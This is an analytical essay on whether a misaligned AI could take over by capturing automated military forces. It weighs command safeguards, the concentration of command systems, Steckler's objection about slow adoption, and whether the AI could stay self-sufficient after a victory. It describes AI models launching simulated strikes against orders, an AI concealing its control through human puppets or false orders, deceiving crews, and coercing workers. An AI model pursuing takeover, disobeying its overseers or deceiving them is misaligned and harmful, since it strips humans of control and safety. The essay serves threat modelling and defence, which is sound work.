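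The claim that machines do not refuse orders oversimplifies how current AI behaves. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes an experiment that put twelve language models, including GPT-4o and o1, in the role of national decision-makers. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The models are now old and the strikes were only simulated, but the results show that an AI can disobey. A soldier's refusal can protect people by stopping a bad order, whereas these models took drastic action that a human had forbidden. Engineers could try to build in the protective kind of refusal, for example by training military AI to reject illegal commands. Whether automated units refuse orders is therefore partly a design decision, and the people who make it may prefer obedience.

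### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already give very few people control of overwhelming force. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, American doctrine defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through established lines of command. Torges argues that militaries could adapt three kinds of safeguards that nuclear states have developed for this concentration of control.

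He calls the first integrity of command, meaning the force acts only on genuine orders. Militaries achieve it by authenticating orders cryptographically and hardening the systems that transmit them. Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids weaknesses shared by every part. Soundness of command checks the orders themselves. It may require more than one party to commit the force, or it may let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

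Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their own control, and to resist soundness, which limits it. He seems right about the incentives. He also thinks that integrity and containment protect against misaligned systems as well as outside attackers, but authentication protects much less against an AI that the military has put in charge of a node, because that AI can send genuine orders instead of having to forge them as an outsider would.

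Help Net Security describes how such a system could produce correct authentication logs and encrypted exchanges while its internal reasoning moved towards a strike that its allies had not agreed to. Inspectors have no instrument for detecting this. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of what the model will do.

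Protection against a misaligned AI therefore has to come mostly from containment. Requiring two parties to agree would also help, provided they were independent. If both were copies of the same model, the second approval would add very little.

### An illustration with 1,000 units

In a hypothetical military of 1,000 equally strong units, 300 are autonomous, and 180 of those share one command system. Compromising that system would give an attacker control of 18 per cent of the force. If the military split the system into six separate parts, each directing 30 units, a single compromise would give the attacker only 3 per cent.

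Splitting the system makes it more likely that some part will be compromised, but much less likely that every unit will be lost. Suppose each command system has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in a given period, and the six parts fail independently. The chance that at least one fails is then about 47 per cent, but the chance of losing all 180 units falls from one in ten to one in a million. The average loss stays at 18 units, because six 10 per cent chances of losing 30 units add up to the same average as one 10 per cent chance of losing 180. Splitting the system should still greatly reduce the risk of a takeover, because an army can defeat 30 rogue units far more easily than 180.

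The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the parts fail independently. If all six run the same misaligned model, they could all turn against the military at once, and having six systems would add no protection. The Forethought report recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. To guard against misaligned AI, the second rule would also have to limit how much any single model controls.

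Buying from several contractors may not be enough, since they can build on the same underlying model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a related problem, in which commanders lose the variety of views that helps people recognise what a shared model cannot. Even models from different developers might go wrong in similar ways. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. If he is right, six suppliers who used those methods would be less independent than they looked.

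### What the crewed units could still do

On numbers alone, the AI's share of the weapons is not decisive in either version. In the version with one shared command system, the AI holds 180 units and faces 700 crewed units and the 120 autonomous units that use other systems. Each captured unit would have to disable between four and five others to defeat all 820. With the system split into six, the AI would have 30 units, and each would have to disable more than 32.

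Real units differ in strength, however, and the autonomous ones might be among the strongest. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026), Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for large, expensive aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, which flies alongside crewed fighters. Small, cheap drones have less room for computers and batteries, so he expects them to need human operators for longer. If the large aircraft were captured, they would also have the advantage of surprise, since they might already be flying next to the pilots they attacked.

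The Forethought report points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. That precedent fits a human plotter better than an AI. Soldiers who stay in barracks during a coup can hope to keep their jobs under the new government, but not if they know that a machine is turning their own weapons on them. An AI with 18 per cent of the force would therefore have reason to conceal who was in charge, perhaps by acting through a human leader or issuing false orders.

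An AI could use false information to neutralise some crewed units without controlling their weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that someone could tamper with the software that advises commanders so that it behaved normally in tests but later directed forces against their allies. A crew can reject an order that contradicts what it sees, but it may see very little of a distant target. The number of targets also makes checking harder. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude had raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock, although many people share the work.

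People who mainly approve a machine's suggestions also tend to stop paying attention. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, compares them to the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The machine halted often and gave unhelpful error messages, so operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Faulty software caused six overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted the machine repeatedly without realising that each restart delivered another overdose.

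Still, an AI that misleads a crew has much weaker control than one that flies the aircraft. It could send the crew to the wrong place or keep them waiting for instructions, but it could not openly order them to help it rule. Each strange order would also give people another reason to phone someone and check. Deception might keep many of the 700 units out of the fight for hours or days, which would matter if the AI could win in that time. A longer war would favour the people, who could also cut off the fuel and repairs that captured machines need.

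This result depends heavily on how much of the force is autonomous. If the share rose from 30 to 80 per cent, and 60 per cent of the autonomous units still used one command system, a single compromise would capture 480 units and leave 520 to oppose them. The dispute over capture is therefore largely about whether a real military will ever come close to figures like these.

### Steckler's objection

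Steckler thinks the US military is unlikely to hand over enough control. He describes a force of more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories, with hundreds of warships, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment needs people to operate it, sits behind physical security and has no connection to the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

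People still have to launch the drones now in service. Someone must switch on a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, and crews must load larger attack drones onto catapults. Most of these drones use narrow AI built for a single purpose, not the general models that worry writers on AI takeover. Steckler argues that before an AI could capture the force, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that does not yet exist.

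Steckler expects any replacement of existing weapons with autonomous ones to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. He adds that a similarly slow transition would give the world time to become more alert to the risks of AI.

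Steckler's earlier study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives much of the evidence for this. It covers eight kinds of barrier to the spread of AI in the US military, with autonomous drones as the main example. He found that even in Ukraine, where drones are used on a huge scale, every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot and often a whole crew. According to a report he cites, AI guidance has raised the proportion of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But Ukraine still relies heavily on pilots, and trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. The head of one autonomous drone maker called the progress of swarming "overstated".

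American purchasing has been slower still. In 2023 the government launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Getting troops to use such systems has also been difficult. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow, and some units left the drones behind when they deployed. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. An AI that planned to seize automated weapons from the US military would therefore have to wait a long time for the military to adopt them.

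This account of the US military in 2026 is convincing. Steckler wrote both the study and the October essay, so the study isn't independent confirmation, but it draws on interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers as well as his own service. It is much less informative about China's military, which might automate at a different pace.

#### Software moves faster than aircraft

The obstacles that Steckler describes apply most strongly to machines. Office and headquarters software has spread much faster. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, an AI service for Pentagon staff, has reached 1.5 million users. AI is also close to decisions about force. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article for War on the Rocks, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe it as being at the heart of American warfighting after Operation Epic Fury,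 the campaign against Iran. US Central Command used Claude in that campaign through a targeting platform called Maven. The campaign involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that adoption may stay confined to a few offices unless the Pentagon does more to support it, so a large number of users does not prove that the whole force depends on AI.

This difference in speed affects which kind of control an AI might gain. An AI cannot fly a helicopter that has no autopilot, and Steckler's evidence suggests that such equipment will remain common for years. An AI that drafts orders and selects targets could influence the helicopter's crew much sooner. His examples are strong evidence against direct control of the present arsenal but weaker evidence against misdirection of its crews, which would not require new aircraft.

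A military could also add autonomous units without retiring the old ones. If the imaginary army kept its 1,000 units and bought 3,000 autonomous ones, its 700 crews would fall from 70 per cent of the force to 17.5 per cent. This expansion would still face the industrial barriers in the Carnegie study. The United States relies on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals, and one manufacturer said that building drones without Chinese components was "literally 100 times more expensive". But some projects move faster. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone in the summer of 2025, and Steckler reports that the drone was in combat use less than a year later.

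### Do the unlikely steps multiply?

Steckler grants that each obstacle could be overcome, but he thinks takeover by force is improbable because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. The AI would have to want to take over and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it.

This reasoning is sound if the steps are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that capture requires five steps, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. If none affects the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent.

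Now suppose that a major war has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that each step is 80 per cent likely in wartime but only 17.5 per cent likely in peacetime. The overall chance of each step is still 30 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3. But the chance of all five is now 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.175⁵, or about 6.6 per cent, which is 27 times as high as before. Almost all of that risk comes from the wartime case.

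One reason to take this possibility seriously is Steckler's own conclusion, in the Carnegie study, that a total war with an equal adversary would reduce most but not all of the eight barriers.

| Barrier | Example in the Carnegie study | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for reliable autonomy | More research, but no overnight solution |
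| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Wider acceptance of new tools |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the armed services' existing contracts | Faster reviews |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Stronger political will |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on Chinese parts | More money, but new factories and suppliers still take time |
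| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter needed six years of development and tests after its first flight | Much shorter tests: Ukraine cut approval from one or two years to as little as two weeks |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without guidance on how to use them | Still highly complex |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some faster approvals, but commanders probably keep their authority |

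War does least to lower the barriers that an automated army most needs to overcome. Steckler warns that the United States might be unable to transform its forces in time once a major war had begun. In the invented calculation, if one of the five steps stays at 30 per cent in both war and peace, perhaps because factories cannot expand any faster, the combined chance drops from 6.6 to about 2.5 per cent. That is still ten times the result for independent steps, so a bottleneck that war cannot remove weakens the objection to Steckler's argument but does not defeat it.

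Common causes other than war could also make several steps easier at once. An unusually capable AI could help to solve the remaining technical problems, plan the factories, reassure the generals and hide its own aims. Cuts to testing could both speed up the use of autonomous weapons and make a misaligned system harder to detect. Such cuts have already begun in peacetime. According to Steckler, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent in May 2025. Common causes can also help the defenders. A public disaster involving a military AI might lead governments to restore testing, separate their command systems and keep more crews, all within a few months.

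Multiplying probabilities also gives the chance of only one path to takeover, and there could be others. The introduction to Christiano's lectures lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons among the advantages he thinks AI systems would have over humanity. He believes there is a high risk of takeover within three years, and something like an even chance if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He says such numbers are subjective opinions that no quantitative model supports, so they cannot refute Steckler's estimate. But an AI that found the armed forces too well guarded or too old-fashioned to capture could turn to weapons that nobody had built yet.

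## What captured weapons cannot do for an AI that has won

Captured weapons would help an AI win a war more than they would help it keep its hardware running afterwards. Even if it captured a decisive share of the world's armed forces and nobody remained who could fight it, its servers would still run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and somebody would have to replace a cooling pump when it failed.

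According to a 2025 report by RAND, an American think tank, an AI could cause human extinction only if it could survive without people to maintain it. The Sociable, a technology news site, says RAND considered nuclear war, pandemics and gases that would overheat the planet. In each case, the AI would also need to want extinction, connect to key physical systems, and persuade or deceive people. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI.

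Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model Karnofsky used, sets a stricter standard in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a population of AI systems completely self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. To survive without growing, an AI that had won would need only to run, repair and replace its existing hardware.

### What the hardware needs

To survive, the AI would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts, chip production, mining, transport and dexterous repair, all of which people now provide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, need about 150 megawatts, including servers and network switches. The cooling system has to remove nearly all of that energy as heat. Technicians often make small, fiddly repairs,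 such as unplugging an optical transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light, and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fibre. Cotra lists the work needed for new chips, including mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching them with lithography machines and constructing buildings to house the chips.

An army's machines can do very little of this work. The table leaves out the mechanics, drivers and engineers who serve alongside them.

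| Need | Missiles | Combat aircraft | Tanks | Small drones | Military trucks | Engineering vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Inspect power lines | Deliver fuel and generators | Clear ground for lines and plants |
| Cooling | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Spot leaks | Deliver water and pumps | Dig trenches for pipes |
| Spare parts | Scrap | Scrap electronics | Scrap metal | A few motors and batteries | Deliver parts | Lift heavy parts |
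| Chip production | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Deliver materials | Prepare a site |
| Mining | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Survey a site | Haul ore | Dig and move ore |
| Transport | Nothing | Small loads | Tow vehicles | Tiny loads | Most loads that go by road | Short hauls |
| Dexterous repair | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The trucks and diggers, the least warlike machines in the table, are the most useful after a victory, but even they need drivers unless someone has automated them. Civilian robots and vehicles could fill some of the remaining gaps.

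The case against relying on capture alone is that weapons can only destroy things or threaten to destroy them, while AI systems depend on human labour for their upkeep. An AI that won with captured weapons alone would therefore have to keep people working or lose the machines it runs on. This argument assumes that the AI wants to survive. An AI whose only goal was to kill everyone would have no reason to keep its servers running afterwards.

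The claim about labour is true of present technology but may not stay true. Another issue of Planned Obsolescence points out that taking away all the people would still reduce output to zero in every major sector of the economy. Tractors have greatly increased what farmers can grow, but they would stand idle with nobody to operate them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything in a sector without people, however slowly. Capturing a tank battalion would not bring the electricity industry any closer to that point.

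Nobody seems to have counted the people AI depends on. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, agrees.

### Ruling people or replacing them

What the AI wants from its victory partly determines how much this dependence matters. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI could kill everyone and perish with them, or enslave everyone, without having any robots. It needs infrastructure that works without people only if it wants to keep ruling after they are gone.

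The post describes nanotechnology as ideal for this purpose, partly because it could also provide better computers than chips do, but then assumes it does not work and describes another route. In this scenario, the AI takes over one country through human puppets, spends about a year on robots that build more robots, and attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. Taking over the government gives the AI the country's nuclear arsenal, so it does part of the killing with captured weapons, but only the robots can keep it running afterwards.

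The one-year estimate is hard to believe. The post projects robot infrastructure comparable in size to the world economy and identifies chip factories as the main difficulty, but it gives no production figures. This doesn't undermine its central claim, which is about what the AI needs rather than how soon it could get it.

### How long would the chips last?

An AI that killed its maintainers would lose its chips gradually. If 5 per cent of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77 per cent would remain after five years (0.95⁵) and 60 per cent after ten (0.95¹⁰). The 5 per cent figure is invented, but published failure records provide a rough check on it.

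Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides a long record of failures in graphics processors, or GPUs, the kind of chip that most AI systems run on. It had 18,688 of them. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports one failure a day among 9,500 replacement GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 older ones, or 3.8 and 20 per cent a year. For newer chips, Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* covers a run in which Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times, which together come to about 9 per cent of the chips a year.

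| Assumed source of losses | Lost each year | Left after five years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| Titan, replacement GPUs | 3.8% | 82% | 68% |
| Titan, older GPUs | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3 run, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 62% | 39% |

The last three rows probably exaggerate the permanent losses. An interrupted training run can often restart on the same chip, and some of Titan's errors were transient. The older Titan GPUs also had a manufacturing fault, so the 20 per cent figure comes from a bad batch. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke uses survival records from the same machine to show that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the best-cooled cages lasted three years. He traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous source in a social media post. An annual loss of about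 5 per cent therefore seems reasonable for the chips themselves.

Whole servers fail more often than their chips, because a dead power supply or network card can also put a server out of use. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many of the faults needing repair by the supplier. At those rates, only 54 to 78 per cent of the equipment would still work after a year without repairs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives one failure for every 50,000 hours of H100 use, or about 17.5 per cent a year, but that figure also seems to include every kind of fault. Software can keep a system going despite such losses. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes automatic tools that find and remove faulty servers, but these tools cannot repair them.

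An AI could tolerate more failures if it stopped training new models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that thousands of chips work in step during training, so one GPU failure may force the entire job to restart. Separate copies of a finished model could keep running if one stopped.

Microsoft has shown that servers can run for two years without anyone touching them. In 2018 it lowered a sealed capsule with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland. When it raised the capsule in 2020, fewer than 1 per cent of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, as Teague and colleagues report. Dry nitrogen inside the capsule prevented corrosion, and there were no technicians to dislodge cables by accident. However, the servers had no GPUs, and people on shore supplied the electricity throughout.

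### Power and cooling

The electricity supply would probably fail long before most of the chips did. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, gas and coal stations need fuel, and storms bring down lines that crews must repair. Without people, much of a national grid could collapse within days. A dam or a solar farm might keep producing electricity for longer, but that would help only if its connection to the data centre also held.

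Cooling failures would damage the chips as well as stopping them. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which analyses more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation, finds that heat was the main contributor to GPU failure and that reliability depended heavily on how well the machine removed it. The GPUs highest in a rack failed sooner and more often than those below. An AI could protect its chips by running them more slowly, but it would then be able to do less of the thinking it needed to plan repairs.

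Chips fail one at a time, but a power cut stops a whole data centre, so the number of chips still working depends more on whether the buildings keep running than on how often individual chips fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each data centre has a 30 per cent chance every year of permanently losing its power or cooling. After five years, 17 per cent of the data centres would still be running. If those had lost 5 per cent of their chips each year, 13 per cent of the original chips would still be working, compared with 77 per cent if every data centre had kept its power and cooling.

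### Could a few robots scavenge and rebuild?

Robots might not need a working economy if they could salvage what they need from the remains of one. In one hypothetical case, everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI, as capable as a brilliant engineer, running on one chip with its own solar panel. It remotely controls two robots, which search houses and abandoned data centres for more chips. Each chip can run another copy of the AI. Solar panels last 25 or 30 years, and well-kept GPUs may last for decades. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it, and together they assemble more robots from car parts. With nobody left to threaten it, the AI can take as long as it likes to learn to make new chips.

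The objection is that the robots would stop working within weeks or months because the grid and long supply chains they depend on would no longer exist. An independent solar panel can replace the grid, at least for a small group of robots. Parts are harder to replace. A robot made from scrap is likely to be clumsier than the one that built it, and its own copies could be clumsier still.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether an average robot can build more than one working replacement before it wears out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that building a robot from scrap takes 100 weeks of robot labour. If each robot lasts 50 weeks, it builds half a replacement and the population dies out. If each lasts 200 weeks, the population doubles every generation. This is why Lee worries so much about repairs. He gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because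 a motor in its elbow has worn down.

The amount of computing power each robot needs also matters. If one chip can run both a capable AI and a robot, the chips in the world's homes and data centres would be enough to run an enormous number of robot workers. If each robot needs thousands of chips working together, the AI would need an intact data centre, with its power and cooling, from the first day.

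Making new chips would be the hardest part. Lee suspects that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Many workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a more general intelligence could learn the rest by experiment. The AI could also choose simpler equipment. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits on a wafer, but too slowly for an industry that has to compete on cost. An AI without competitors could make up for the low speed by building many machines.

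Scavenging therefore seems possible in principle for an AI that has an independent power supply, reasonably durable robots and no enemies. It would be a reckless plan, since a few early accidents could end it. Winning with captured weapons would also make scavenging harder, because any missiles that hit power stations or chip factories would leave the robots less to scavenge.

### Workers, stockpiles and patience

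An AI with captured missiles could threaten people to make them maintain it. These people would not all need special skills if the AI told them what to do, as it does in Shulman's account and *AI 2027*. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks a society run this way might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. But he expects it to need far more than a thousand people because the jobs are widely scattered and, if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, for example, someone has to be there.

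Even 30 million workers would be less than half a per cent of humanity, though they would need other people to feed and house them. Missiles are also poorly suited to supervising workers. An AI could use them to punish a strike, but killing a power station's crew would shut the station down. Workers could damage equipment in ways that looked like ordinary wear. Their bargaining power would depend on acting together, which would be difficult if the AI read their messages and controlled their food.

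Deception would avoid much of this trouble, because people who didn't know that an AI had taken power would keep working for their usual pay. An AI ruling through a human government might be able to hide its control. Hiding it would be much harder after an open war fought with captured missiles, unless people blamed another country for the attack.

Stockpiles of spare chips would keep an AI running for longer. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimates that, to cope with GPU failures, large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity than they use. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, a 20 per cent reserve would keep a data centre at full strength for about four years, provided something could install the spares. An AI that would later have no way to install spares could connect them all in advance, but they would then fail too. To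 have 100 working chips after ten years, it would have to start with 167, or more than 900 at the failure rate of Titan's older GPUs.

Spares can be hard to find even with the world's chip industry intact, as Oak Ridge learned with its Titan supercomputer. When GPU failures peaked, the machine was about three and a half years old and Nvidia had stopped making the part. By July 2017 the laboratory had managed to replace about half of the GPUs.

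Fuel is bulkier. If a litre of diesel yields 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, a 150-megawatt data centre would burn about 330 million litres a year, roughly the cargo of a supertanker. Solar panels and batteries would avoid fuel deliveries, but they would cover a lot of land and still need maintenance.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI could wait once people had lost control, because they would probably never regain it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction must follow quickly or not at all. But it assumes that the AI's control is secure, which may not be true if that control depends on reluctant workers and ageing machines.

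If the AI waited before attacking, people might build the robots it needed, but it would then no longer be relying on captured weapons alone. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He doubts that engineers will soon match the human hand or make humanoid robots cheap and durable. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still have not. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, in which case better AI would remove much of the obstacle.

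### The vulnerable interval

An AI that wins before it is self-sufficient remains vulnerable until its machines can maintain and replace themselves. No army can defeat it, but it still depends on people, or on hardware that is wearing out. Killing its human workers during this time would endanger the AI as well.

How long rebuilding takes depends mainly on how much of the work machines can already do when the AI wins, and the time available depends on how quickly its hardware decays. If the AI needed 60 per cent of its chips to direct the rebuilding, it would have ten years if 5 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, but little more than two years if 20 per cent did. If its power supply failed, it might have only days.

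People who lost the war might therefore still be able to reverse the result, for example by refusing to run the power stations. If they could, the AI would not yet have completed a takeover, which by definition is irreversible. But the AI's dependence on them does not guarantee that they could. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while relying on humans for important physical tasks.

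She would like researchers to track how many people AI systems need, because an AI that needed only thousands or hundreds, rather than a million, could get by with a small group of willing helpers or prisoners. Companies have commercial reasons to automate power stations, mines and chip factories whether or not anyone fears a takeover. As they automate, the time an AI would still depend on people after a victory would shrink, and it would have less to lose by capturing an arsenal and using it.

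## Building robots, factories and weapons anew

The need for workers has always slowed industrial growth, because factories can make machines but not the people who run them. Robots that could do every factory job would remove this limit, since they could make more robots. If robots mined ore, made parts, assembled other robots and built factories and power stations, each batch would help to produce a larger one. Captured weapons could not make an AI self-sufficient, but control of this process would, and the AI could also use some of the factories to make weapons.

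If the number of robots doubles at regular intervals, it follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time that has passed and T is the doubling time. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 robots have to become 100 million. This thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It would last about ten years if T were one year, but only two and a half if T were three months.

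The starting number matters less. An AI that began with a million robots would save a little over three of the ten doublings. Most of the growth comes late. With a doubling time of one year, there would be only 3.2 million robots after five years, and half of the final 100 million would be built in the last year.

The formula works only if everything the robots need doubles along with them. If a shortage of one part limited production to 500,000 robots a year, the stock would grow by that amount each year and take 200 years to reach 100 million. Wear matters less. If factories made enough robots each year to double the stock, but a fifth of the old ones broke down each year, the thousandfold increase would take nearly twelve years instead of ten.

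### Today's humanoid robots

The 100,000 robots in the example are close to the number of humanoids that now exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production had doubled every six months since 2022. Counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), while another research firm's figure is 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies report many more. One claims over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another puts the Chinese total above 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments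 top 40,000 units*, 2026). The bodies may define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently.

The two research firms expect 50,000 to 60,000 shipments in all of 2026. Together with earlier output, that would bring the world total to perhaps 70,000 or 80,000. The total would be about 100,000 if the highest Chinese count is right and the second half of the year matches the first.

Few of these machines could help to build another robot. Denain and Rivière say most of today's humanoids can do little useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. The firm behind WAM's figures classifies more than 70 per cent of recent shipments as industrial or commercial, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, but a sale to a factory does not show that the robot does a worker's job. Robotic arms already help to make other robots, so their numbers are a better guide to the supply of productive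 machines. Factories made about 570,000 arms in 2025, and on the recent trend annual production doubles about every eight years.

### Where the estimates of doubling time come from

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, much as in Shulman's account, and physical output might rise tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the whole system could copy itself about once a year using existing physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology might allow machines to copy themselves in days or weeks. The second-stage estimate is the easiest to check because other researchers have reached similar figures by different methods.

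MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect a gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. Output could then double every few years or even every few months. One of their calculations starts from the one to three years it takes to build power stations and high-tech factories. They suppose that automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years, and that three-quarters of them would build new factories while the rest made other goods. The number of factories would then grow by 75 per cent every two years and double roughly every two and a half. The construction times come from real projects, but the two years for a factory to reproduce itself is an assumption.

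Their other calculation is financial. A robot that worked almost around the clock might do five times the work of an employee on $50,000 a year, and earn $250,000. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double in that time.

This calculation depends on human wages, which would probably fall as robots spread. If competition pushed the wage down to $10,000, the same robot would earn $25,000 a year after running costs and take four years to pay for itself. Cheaper robots would offset part of the fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robots might follow solar panels, whose price has dropped by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. If so, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut the price by 97.5 per cent. Even if a robot quickly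 earned back its price, factories might not be able to build another as quickly. Outside investors might buy robots faster than the robots could pay for themselves, in which case factory capacity would limit how fast the number of robots grew.

#### What American industries buy from one another

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from physical production. Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The tables based on their answers show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate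 the fastest such a system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* puts this rate at 0.56 a year if equipment runs for its present hours, a doubling time of about 15 months. At the long hours of a national emergency, the rate rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to 10.5 months. The price of robots has little effect, since even free labour would raise the rate at present hours only from 0.56 to 0.61. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time but leave it well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

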